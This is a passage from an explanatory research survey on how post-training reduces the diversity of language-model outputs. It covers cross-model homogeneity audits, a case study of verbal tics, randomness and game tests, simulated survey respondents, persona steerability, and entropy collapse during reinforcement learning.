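No single training stage always causes most of the diversity loss. In Olmo 3's Think branch, SFT removed 56% of the base model's diversity in stories and DPO only 6%. In the Tulu models examined in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, however, the dissimilarity of stories fell about three times as much at DPO as at SFT. Either SFT or preference training can cause a large loss, and which causes more depends on the data and on how much diversity the earlier stages left.

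There is less evidence that RLHF itself reduces output diversity than its reputation suggests. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO and RLVR, so its results don't show the effect of reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human preferences. The main evidence for that effect here is Kirk and colleagues' study, which found a clear loss of diversity on one of two tasks.

These comparisons also cover only small open models. The Olmo 3 checkpoints have 7 billion parameters and all come from one base model. The survey and code experiments used models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely release the base models or intermediate checkpoints that outside researchers would need to repeat the comparisons.

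The hardest problem is that data and method changed together. Karouzos and colleagues say in their abstract that data composition determines the collapse, but they never varied the data alone. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from many, and then give both the same preference training. Karouzos and colleagues name experiments of this kind as future work.

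## Similar answers and favorite phrases across deployed models

Outside researchers without access to a developer's checkpoints can still send the same requests to many finished models and compare the answers. These audits measure how much variety people get from one assistant and how much more they would get by also asking a competitor's.

### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is the audit that most later audits respond to. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out requests with many acceptable answers from WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots. This gave them 26,070 requests, more than half of them for creative writing. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported 25 models in detail.

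Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The researchers compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The average between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.81. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

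In the paper's most famous example, Jiang and colleagues asked the 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. Most fell in a large cluster around "time is a river", and a smaller cluster contained comparisons of time to a weaver.

### The choice of baseline

Answers to the same question always share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.8 is less notable than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that any competent writer's answers would score above this baseline just by staying on topic. They instead used pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and one about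 a thief. These pairs came from 43 of the original models, whose answers Jiang and colleagues had shared.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but Schaeffer and colleagues still found an excess. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of answer pairs from the same model exceeded a similarity of 0.8, even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas. The ratio is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues say they used the same setup as in their main test, which counted averages for whole requests. If the 61% also refers to averages, it isn't comparable with a share of individual pairs.

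The time metaphors had one dominant idea, not two. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Among answers from the 43 original models, 90% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Among new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% mentioned a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so its results overstate how repetitive metaphors are in general. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the clusters more cautiously, as two "visually prominent regions" of the plot, and say that the comparison with different requests is not a matched baseline.

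Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Jiang and colleagues picked the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request, and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if answers didn't depend on the model at all, the 50 would come from about 22. An average of eight is therefore evidence that the models' answers partly overlap, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

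Newer models are no less repetitive by the original measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across the 12 metaphor topics.

### Comparisons with people

People also call time a river, so we need human answers for comparison to tell whether the models' answers are unusually narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource some but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Other researchers have compared models with people on different tasks. On NoveltyBench, which counts answers that a user would find meaningfully different, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that 20 leading models were significantly less diverse than human writers. Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. *Ordinary, Reasonable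 Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another much more than people's did, even after adjusting for the structure of the answers.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words, which avoided the need for embeddings. It sent 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, usually eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to autumn 2026 releases, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. When the prompt was only "Pick a word", 46% of replies were "serendipity".

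For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with surveys in which people listed members of each category, counting only each person's first answer. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of people's. The table shows how much individual answers differ.

| Answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (a tree) | 31% | 95% |
| Doctor (an occupation) | 33% | 32% |
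| Orange (a fruit) | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato (a vegetable) | 11% | 0.2% |
| United States (a country) | 66% | 0.2% |

The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, while the models had to choose one. The gap remained when each model was counted only once. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's.

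The one-word limit didn't cause the agreement either. When models could write more, "oak" still came first in 95% of replies about trees. The limit did change the most common answer for names of people, which was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

Asking a second assistant often wouldn't help, because models that avoid the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. Of the replies to the condiment prompt that weren't "ketchup", 91% were "mustard". But some models are much less conventional than others. Parikh scored each model by the average of −log₂(p), where p is the estimated share of other models' replies that match its answer. A score of 1 means a model's answers typically match half of the other models' replies, and each extra point halves that share. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30, or a share of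 about 2.5%.

These scores describe the models as companies serve them, including settings that users may not control. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 services showed no drop in variety. Reasoning made the answers more conventional. For 25 models that let users turn it off, the average score was 1.54 with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

### Similar content in different styles

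Two answers can make the same point and still look quite different. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models, mostly open ones, on 279 of the Infinity-Chat requests. They used 25 measures of content and style, and put them on a common scale:

N = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within a model)

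The random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn from all the models and requests. N is 1 when answers from two models are as close as two answers from one model, and 0 when they are no closer than random pairs.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-level content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
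| Overlap of word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Opening template | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The models' answers were far more alike in content than in wording or in how they opened and closed. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) likewise argues that each model has its own idiolect, or distinctive way of using language. N for embeddings is high partly because its baseline includes answers to different requests, a weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. The distance between answers from different models was still 74% greater than the distance between answers from the same model.

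Qiu and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches individual sentences. The correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings of form was only 0.14. An audit that uses only embeddings can therefore make two models seem more interchangeable than readers would find them.

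### Changes between model generations

Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families. Each model's own answers became more similar to one another on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. But answers from different models became less similar on 14 of 21 such measures. A comparison using only embeddings would have missed this second trend, because the models moved closer together by that measure.

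Parikh found no consistent trend in one-word answers. OpenAI's models became more conventional, with scores falling from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose to 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. Across six major developers, newer releases tended to score lower. This tendency was no longer statistically significant when Parikh separated small models from large ones, so it may be partly due to differences in model size.

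### Why different developers' models agree

Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text from one another's models, and they leave the cause to future research. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also lists similar architectures, the shared objective of predicting the next token, and overlapping post-training methods as possible causes. Any of these could make models' answers similar, so researchers can't identify the cause by auditing finished models. They need to examine the base models or change one part of the training at a time.

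**Shared web data** is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models to complete metaphors. With a plain prompt, the answers varied widely. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. Base models can therefore have strong favorites without any post-training, and they share some of these favorites.

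Parikh found further signs of shared preferences in four base models. Given a short list of the most popular answers in each category, these models ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Simple word frequency doesn't explain the favorites. The favorite was the most common word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models rarely gave it when asked for a vegetable.

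Even so, base models may have learned some of their preferences from other companies' assistants rather than from human writing, since recent web text includes chatbot answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data may have contained more assistant-style text.

**Training on other models' outputs.** Developers most often train on other models' outputs during SFT, which is also the stage where Parikh found the largest shift toward the common answers. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 gave the most popular answer 23% of the time as a base model and 54% after SFT, with little change at later stages. Part of that increase is just the model learning to answer the question. Olmo 3's SFT examples also came largely from other developers' models, which fits the idea that imitation spreads favorite answers but doesn't prove it. None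 of these studies ran a direct test, which would train one copy of a base model on answers from people and another on answers from a competitor's assistant.

Fortier and colleagues tested how easily SFT can change a model's favorite metaphor. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1's base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics, and it developed clear favorites for four of the five test topics. They then added one example for each topic and retrained. If the example used the model's existing favorite, that metaphor rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. If it compared the topic to an implausible food, such as time to a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it. The researchers conclude that SFT amplifies existing favorites but can't introduce new ones. The second claim contradicts their own finding that the model learned an implausible metaphor for time when the training data repeated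 it five to seven times.

**Similar preference data.** If raters at different companies like the same answers, their reward models could push separate assistants in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues' evidence on this is indirect. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or comparing each pair. They scored the same answers using six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities 56 language models assigned to the text. These scores tracked the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed.

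Part of this drop is probably statistical. When all the answers have nearly the same average rating, random error accounts for more of the remaining differences, so even a good judge would show a weaker correlation. A weak correlation with human ratings also doesn't show which answers the automated judges preferred, although Parikh cites it as showing that they prefer the most common ones. For preference data to explain why different developers' models give similar answers, the developers' reward models would have to favor the same answers, which Jiang and colleagues' comparison with human ratings didn't test.

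**Similar methods.** The formula for the RLHF optimum gives a reason to expect models to agree even without shared data. If two companies' raters slightly prefer the same answer, a small β can make both models choose it nearly every time. Typicality bias, raters' liking for familiar text, could be one such shared preference. But the stage-by-stage results suggest that preference training adds little agreement after SFT, at least in the open models researchers have tested. Fortier and colleagues found the same pattern in the similarity of answers from Tulu 3 and Olmo 3.

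Post-training can also reduce agreement. In Parikh's census, two DeepSeek models from the same pretraining run scored 1.61 (v3-0324) and 3.23 (v3.2). The older model gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and the newer one did so in seven. The newer model also went through additional training, so the comparison doesn't identify which change mattered, but it shows that models can share pretraining without giving the same conventional answers.

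### Verbal tics and goblins

A verbal tic is a word or phrase that a model overuses across many prompts. The best-known example is "delve", which became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Researchers can tell that a tic has spread by counting words in published text, but they can't tell from those counts what training caused it. Developers can look for the cause in their own training records.

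OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into ChatGPT's word use. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked how often the model used certain words and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and they became even more common with GPT-5.4.

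The increase was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many on average as other responses. Its instructions called for playful language, which could explain some of the difference. OpenAI then compared answers generated during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned the creatures and some of which didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

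OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company thinks the habit spread partly because reinforcement learning doesn't confine a rewarded behavior to the prompts where the model learned it. It also points to developers' reuse of a model's answers as SFT examples, through which a tic can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

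OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding assistant Codex to suppress these mentions.

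This account is unusually specific about which reward encouraged a tic, though OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without that reward to confirm the cause. The drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't confirm it either, because retiring the personality also removed the instructions that encouraged playful language.

Tics can also appear and fade within a single training run. Parikh prompted each of several Olmo 3.1 checkpoints about 200 times to pick a word. The base model never produced "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, but it fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of those examples included a simulated random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word.

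## Tests against a known distribution: random choices, personas and opinions

Researchers can measure how far a model's answers to coin tosses and opinion polls are from the correct distribution. They can't do this when someone asks an assistant to pick a word, because nobody can say how often it should answer "serendipity".

### Random numbers

Janus found that text-davinci-002 favored the number 97, but could not tell what training had caused this. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran a similar test on open models. They compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four models made from it, all at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three were taken from successive stages of the open Tulu 3 recipe: SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning. The fourth, Llama-Instruct, is Meta's chat model. They asked each model for a random integer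 from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

The aligned models favored 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin. People asked for a random number tend to pick 7 too, so post-training may have strengthened a bias the base model learned from human text. West and Potts measured the distance from an even split with chi-squared divergence, which is based on the squared gaps between actual and expected counts. The aligned models' divergence was at least about ten times the base model's. The larger models were further from an even split than the smaller ones.

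West and Potts raised the temperature for each of the smaller aligned models until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, so that a model could consider its earlier choices, the numbers were more evenly spread. Three of the four larger aligned models now had a lower divergence than the base model, at 18 to 23 compared with 29. Among the smaller models, the base model still had a much lower divergence than the aligned models, at 14 compared with 52 or more.

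A model can choose each number equally often overall and still produce sequences that aren't random. The aligned models most often produced lists with no repeated number. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 lists. Fair draws most often contain three repeats, as did the base models' lists. If a list never repeats a number, someone who has seen the first nine can narrow the last one down to two. People also avoid repeats when they try to be random, and West and Potts note that Van Koevering and Kleinberg found this tendency in models' simulated coin flips.

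The prompts also differed. The aligned models received prompts formatted with their chat templates, while the base model received plain text, sometimes with slightly different wording. Yun and colleagues found that a chat template alone can reduce variety, so part of the gap may come from the prompt format.

### Games and poems

A computer can generate random numbers better without a language model, so the model's predictability matters more when it affects a larger task. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favors one move loses to an opponent who notices. The safest approach is to play each move at random a third of the time, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

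West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities. The program always played the move that beats the model's most likely one. For example, if a model gives rock 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the program plays paper. The model then loses 50% of the time and wins 20%, for a net score of −30. They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

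| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

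The base models did best in every column but were far from random. Both SFT and DPO made the models more predictable. In hide-and-seek, SFT worsened the result by 52 points at the smaller size and 45 at the larger, and DPO worsened it by a further 32 and 36. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. In rock-paper-scissors, the aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models didn't consistently show.

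An ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities, so these scores measure the models' predictability rather than how often they would lose to a person.

West and Potts's third test used human judges because poetry has no correct distribution. The base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model, all at the larger size, each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. Judges compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would happen by chance about once in 81 tries if the three models were equally original. It wrote the most pleasant poem on none of the topics and the preferred poem on one.

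These contests judge each model by its best poem out of five, which helps a model whose work is uneven. The base model's median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15, so readers didn't much like its typical poem. Across all the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on judgments like these would learn to score pleasant poems higher, but originality would add almost nothing to a poem's score.

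West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on popular benchmarks were worse at being unpredictable, and they suggest the trade-off may be fundamental. The comparison covers only ten models from one family, and the gap between base and aligned models alone could produce the correlation.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. For example, an assistant might state that each integer from 0 to 10 has a 9.1% chance but pick 7 most of the time. A correct description is the same every time, so training that favors one best answer can improve it. Sampling requires different answers to the same prompt, which an average-reward objective doesn't encourage.

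Whether a model appears to have learned a distribution therefore depends on whether researchers prompt it for percentages or look at the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark with 20 tasks on simulating human behavior, cites work by Cruz and colleagues on this difference and warns that instruction tuning can improve a model's stated answers while making its probabilities less accurate.

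The same problem affects a model's confidence in factual answers. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) stated that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and that post-training reduced its calibration. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes this to preference training amplifying a favored answer, and cites later work by Tian and colleagues as evidence that models trained with RLHF or DPO tend to be confident whether or not they are accurate.

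A model can become less calibrated without becoming less accurate. Suppose a base model gives its top answers a probability of 70%, and they are right 70% of the time. If post-training raises that probability to 98% without changing the top answers, the model is just as accurate but overconfident by 28 percentage points. A higher temperature can often fix this when the answer is one letter on a multiple-choice test, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

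### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey respondents, and the models' answers can be tested against real surveys. In an influential test, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer with the public's answers. The two differed substantially, even when the prompt asked the model to answer as a member of a particular group.

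A simulated population can have the right overall spread of answers without containing distinct individuals, if every simulated person answers at random from the same distribution. *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tests for this by comparing the variation within simulated individuals with the variation across the population. No model in the study was as diverse as people, and models that had gone through preference training were generally less diverse than versions with only instruction tuning.

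Averages can also hide a lack of variety. Suppose half of the public answers 1 and half answers 5 on a five-point scale. A model that always answers 3 matches the average but gives an answer that nobody chose. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, earlier studies found that synthetic surveys can match overall statistics while missing individual variation and the relationships between variables. In the paper's own survey test, the three models that started out too narrow were narrowest on the World Values Survey, the only international survey in the test. The paper didn't test the models' base versions, so its results don't show how much of the narrowing came from post-training.

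Xie, Liang and colleagues introduced a broader test, the benchmark SSDataBench, in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026). It compares data from 15 models with seven social science surveys, four of which follow the same subjects over time. The benchmark covers five types of statistical pattern, so models must match more than the averages. Xie and colleagues found that the models had trouble representing populations when the prompts gave little information about each person. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes their main result as compressed variation among the simulated people, and adds that fine-tuning one model on 1,000 survey records made its overall statistics more realistic on other surveys.

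Researchers who plan a study from simulated answers that vary too little may recruit too few people. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) warns of this risk for models that haven't been tuned on human survey data. The number of participants a study needs is roughly proportional to the variance of their answers. If simulated answers have half the real standard deviation, they have a quarter of the variance, and a study planned from them would recruit about a quarter of the people it needs.

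Other research is more favorable to the models. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) tested models on a large, multi-country Eurobarometer survey. Several models reproduced substantial features of the data without special training, although results varied by model and by the concept measured. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes a growing body of research in which models approximate public opinion, voting preferences and moral judgments surprisingly well.

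A model could produce these results and still show too little variation. For example, it could correctly reproduce the difference between older and younger voters while making the voters within each age group too similar. How useful simulated respondents are therefore depends on whether a study needs the differences between groups or the spread within them.

### One character or many

A base model learns from text by novelists, scientists, teenagers and many others. To predict how a letter will continue, it has to infer what kind of person wrote it. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), Janus argued that such a model is best understood as a simulator that can produce many characters, not as a single character with its own views. On this account, post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. It may also make the model worse at writing as anyone else.

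In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish two possible effects. In default collapse, a model keeps giving one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any in particular. Steerability loss makes the model worse at adopting another perspective when asked. A narrow default can be harmless if users can override it. The paper's example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with meat or dairy by default but switches when it learns that the user is vegan.

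The evidence on whether ordinary post-training reduces steerability is mixed. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks. They also cite Goyal and colleagues, who studied how much models rely on information in the prompt when it contradicts facts they have memorized. This reliance rose and then fell during instruction tuning, so instruction tuning may increase steerability at first and reduce it later.

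Assistants are also easier to put into a role, because they can respond to a one-sentence request, while a base model usually needs a passage in the character's voice to continue. GPT-4.1 mini, a finished OpenAI assistant, was highly steerable on Dierking and colleagues' questions before they trained it further. Ordinary post-training had therefore not removed its steerability, at least for simple two-sided questions.

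### Training models to take one side

Dierking and colleagues then deliberately trained models to favor one side of a disagreement over values. This isolates the effect of one-sided training, but developers usually train deployed models on a combination of many goals and values.

Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions from a dataset called CDEval. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question covers one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and has a reasonable answer for each end. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and keeping the itinerary open reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The researchers trained a separate model toward each end of each dimension, making twelve runs per setup. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with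 a third of the questions on other topics.

Each model received three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt showed the model's default answer. A steering prompt described one side and told the model to answer as that side would. A recognition prompt described one side and asked which answer matched it. A model passed the steering or recognition test on a question only if it gave the right answer for both sides.

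The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 on questions left out of training. The last column shows the results after Dierking and colleagues trained the one-sided models further on recognition questions alone.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
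| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The starting figure of 50% is an average of the runs toward opposite sides, so the original model wasn't necessarily neutral on each dimension. The effects were nearly the same on work and family questions as on other topics. The models had therefore learned a general preference for one side rather than just memorizing answers.

The models lost much less steerability when they answered in their own words. An AI judge rated how strongly each answer supported a given side from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When Dierking and colleagues asked the models to argue against their training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The answers still leaned toward the requested side, but only about half as far as before. They had trained the models only on multiple-choice questions, and much of the near-total failure in the table seems specific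 to that format.

Dierking and colleagues also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. The model almost always defaulted to the trained side at every strength of the KL penalty (β, whose inverse they report), but its steerability varied. It still followed instructions for both sides on more than 80% of questions with β at 2, but on fewer than 25% with β at 0.05. A model can therefore default to one side and still be able to represent the other.

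The RLHF results for Llama 3.1 are harder to interpret. The models chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions with β at 0.2 and on 92% with β at 0.001. Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster under a weaker penalty. But in open-ended answers, the models trained with the weakest penalty ended up more steerable than those trained with β at 0.1, with ratings of 5.38 and 4.31 respectively. The multiple-choice scores may also be unreliable, because with β at 0.1 the two answer letters together received only 13% of the models' probability on average.

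Disagreement in the training data did little to preserve the minority view unless the labels were split almost evenly. Dierking and colleagues switched the preferred answer to the opposite side on 25% of the training questions. With β at 0.001, the final models still chose the majority side by default 93% of the time, about the same as when the labels all agreed. The reward model had learned to score the majority's side higher on nearly every question, so the minority labels had almost no influence. Switching 45% of the answers reduced the majority share to 70%.

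### Recognizing the other side

A model may fail to follow a steering instruction because it can't recognize the requested answer, or because it recognizes the answer but doesn't choose it. Dierking and colleagues found that steering and recognition usually failed together, which points to the first explanation. After a few training updates on recognition questions, Llama 3.1 regained both abilities while mostly keeping its one-sided default. This quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had made the model's knowledge of the other side hard to use but had not erased it.

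This recovery doesn't prove that poor recognition caused the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the steering and recognition prompts are nearly identical, so practice on one could directly improve the other. The recovery was also uneven. In one of the twelve runs, the model's default returned to the untrained side on most questions, and in another only 21% of its open-ended answers were valid. Each setup was run only once per dimension and side, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

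Recognition results differed in a second experiment, in which Dierking and colleagues used Pew survey questions that most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans answered in opposite ways. Before training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions. It could follow instructions for both groups on 46% and recognize both groups' answers on 13%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

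One-sided SFT on these questions reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The overall loss of steerability in this case therefore can't be explained by the model losing its ability to recognize the other group's answer. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%. Further training can make a model better at representing other views even while it keeps a strong default view.

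## Falling entropy when reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning

In math and programming, developers value varied answers mainly because they help the model find correct ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can only reinforce solutions that the model writes during training, so a model that stops trying new approaches won't find better ones. Researchers usually monitor this exploration with token entropy, which is easy to log at every step.

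Token entropy is different from variety in methods or in final answers. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem whose answer is 12. All ten should end in 12, but they could still use different methods, such as algebra, geometry or a search through every case. Token entropy can't show whether the methods differ, because changes in wording also raise it. Identical final answers are a warning sign when they are given to different problems. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority vote.

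### A fast early drop

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks entropy and test accuracy during the training of 11 open base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and code. The training used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. In runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. The last 1,600 updates produced less than 7% of the accuracy gain.

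A simple curve fitted the relationship between accuracy and entropy:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is test accuracy, H is average token entropy in natural logarithms, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and training set. (One summary box in the paper mistakenly puts b inside the exponential.) If a is 10 and b is 50, accuracy is 22.8% at an entropy of 1, 33.5% at 0.5 and 38.9% at 0.1, with a maximum of 40% at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues conclude that models gain accuracy by losing entropy, and that accuracy reaches a predictable ceiling when no entropy is left.

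Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Training Qwen2.5-7B with three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve each time.

But a good fit doesn't show that accuracy rises because entropy falls. In ordinary training, accuracy rises quickly, entropy falls quickly, and both then level off, so a curve with two adjustable constants could relate them even if neither caused the other. One of Cui and colleagues' remedies kept entropy more than ten times as high as in ordinary training and still reached higher accuracy. The ceiling is therefore a forecast for ordinary training, not a limit on what the model can learn. Cui and colleagues also warn that the relationship may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns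 with other models and with training data that the model hadn't written.

### Why entropy falls

At each position, the network gives every possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO, an update changes a token's score by

change in score = η × probability × advantage

where η is the learning rate and the advantage measures how much better answers turn out after this token than on average. Likely tokens move more because the formula multiplies by probability. The same factor drives the rich-get-richer loop that Sinha and colleagues described for whole answers.

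Cui and colleagues combine this rule with an approximation for small updates:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log probability, probability × advantage)

Cov, the covariance, is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when the likely tokens are also the good ones, and can rise when a rare token is better.

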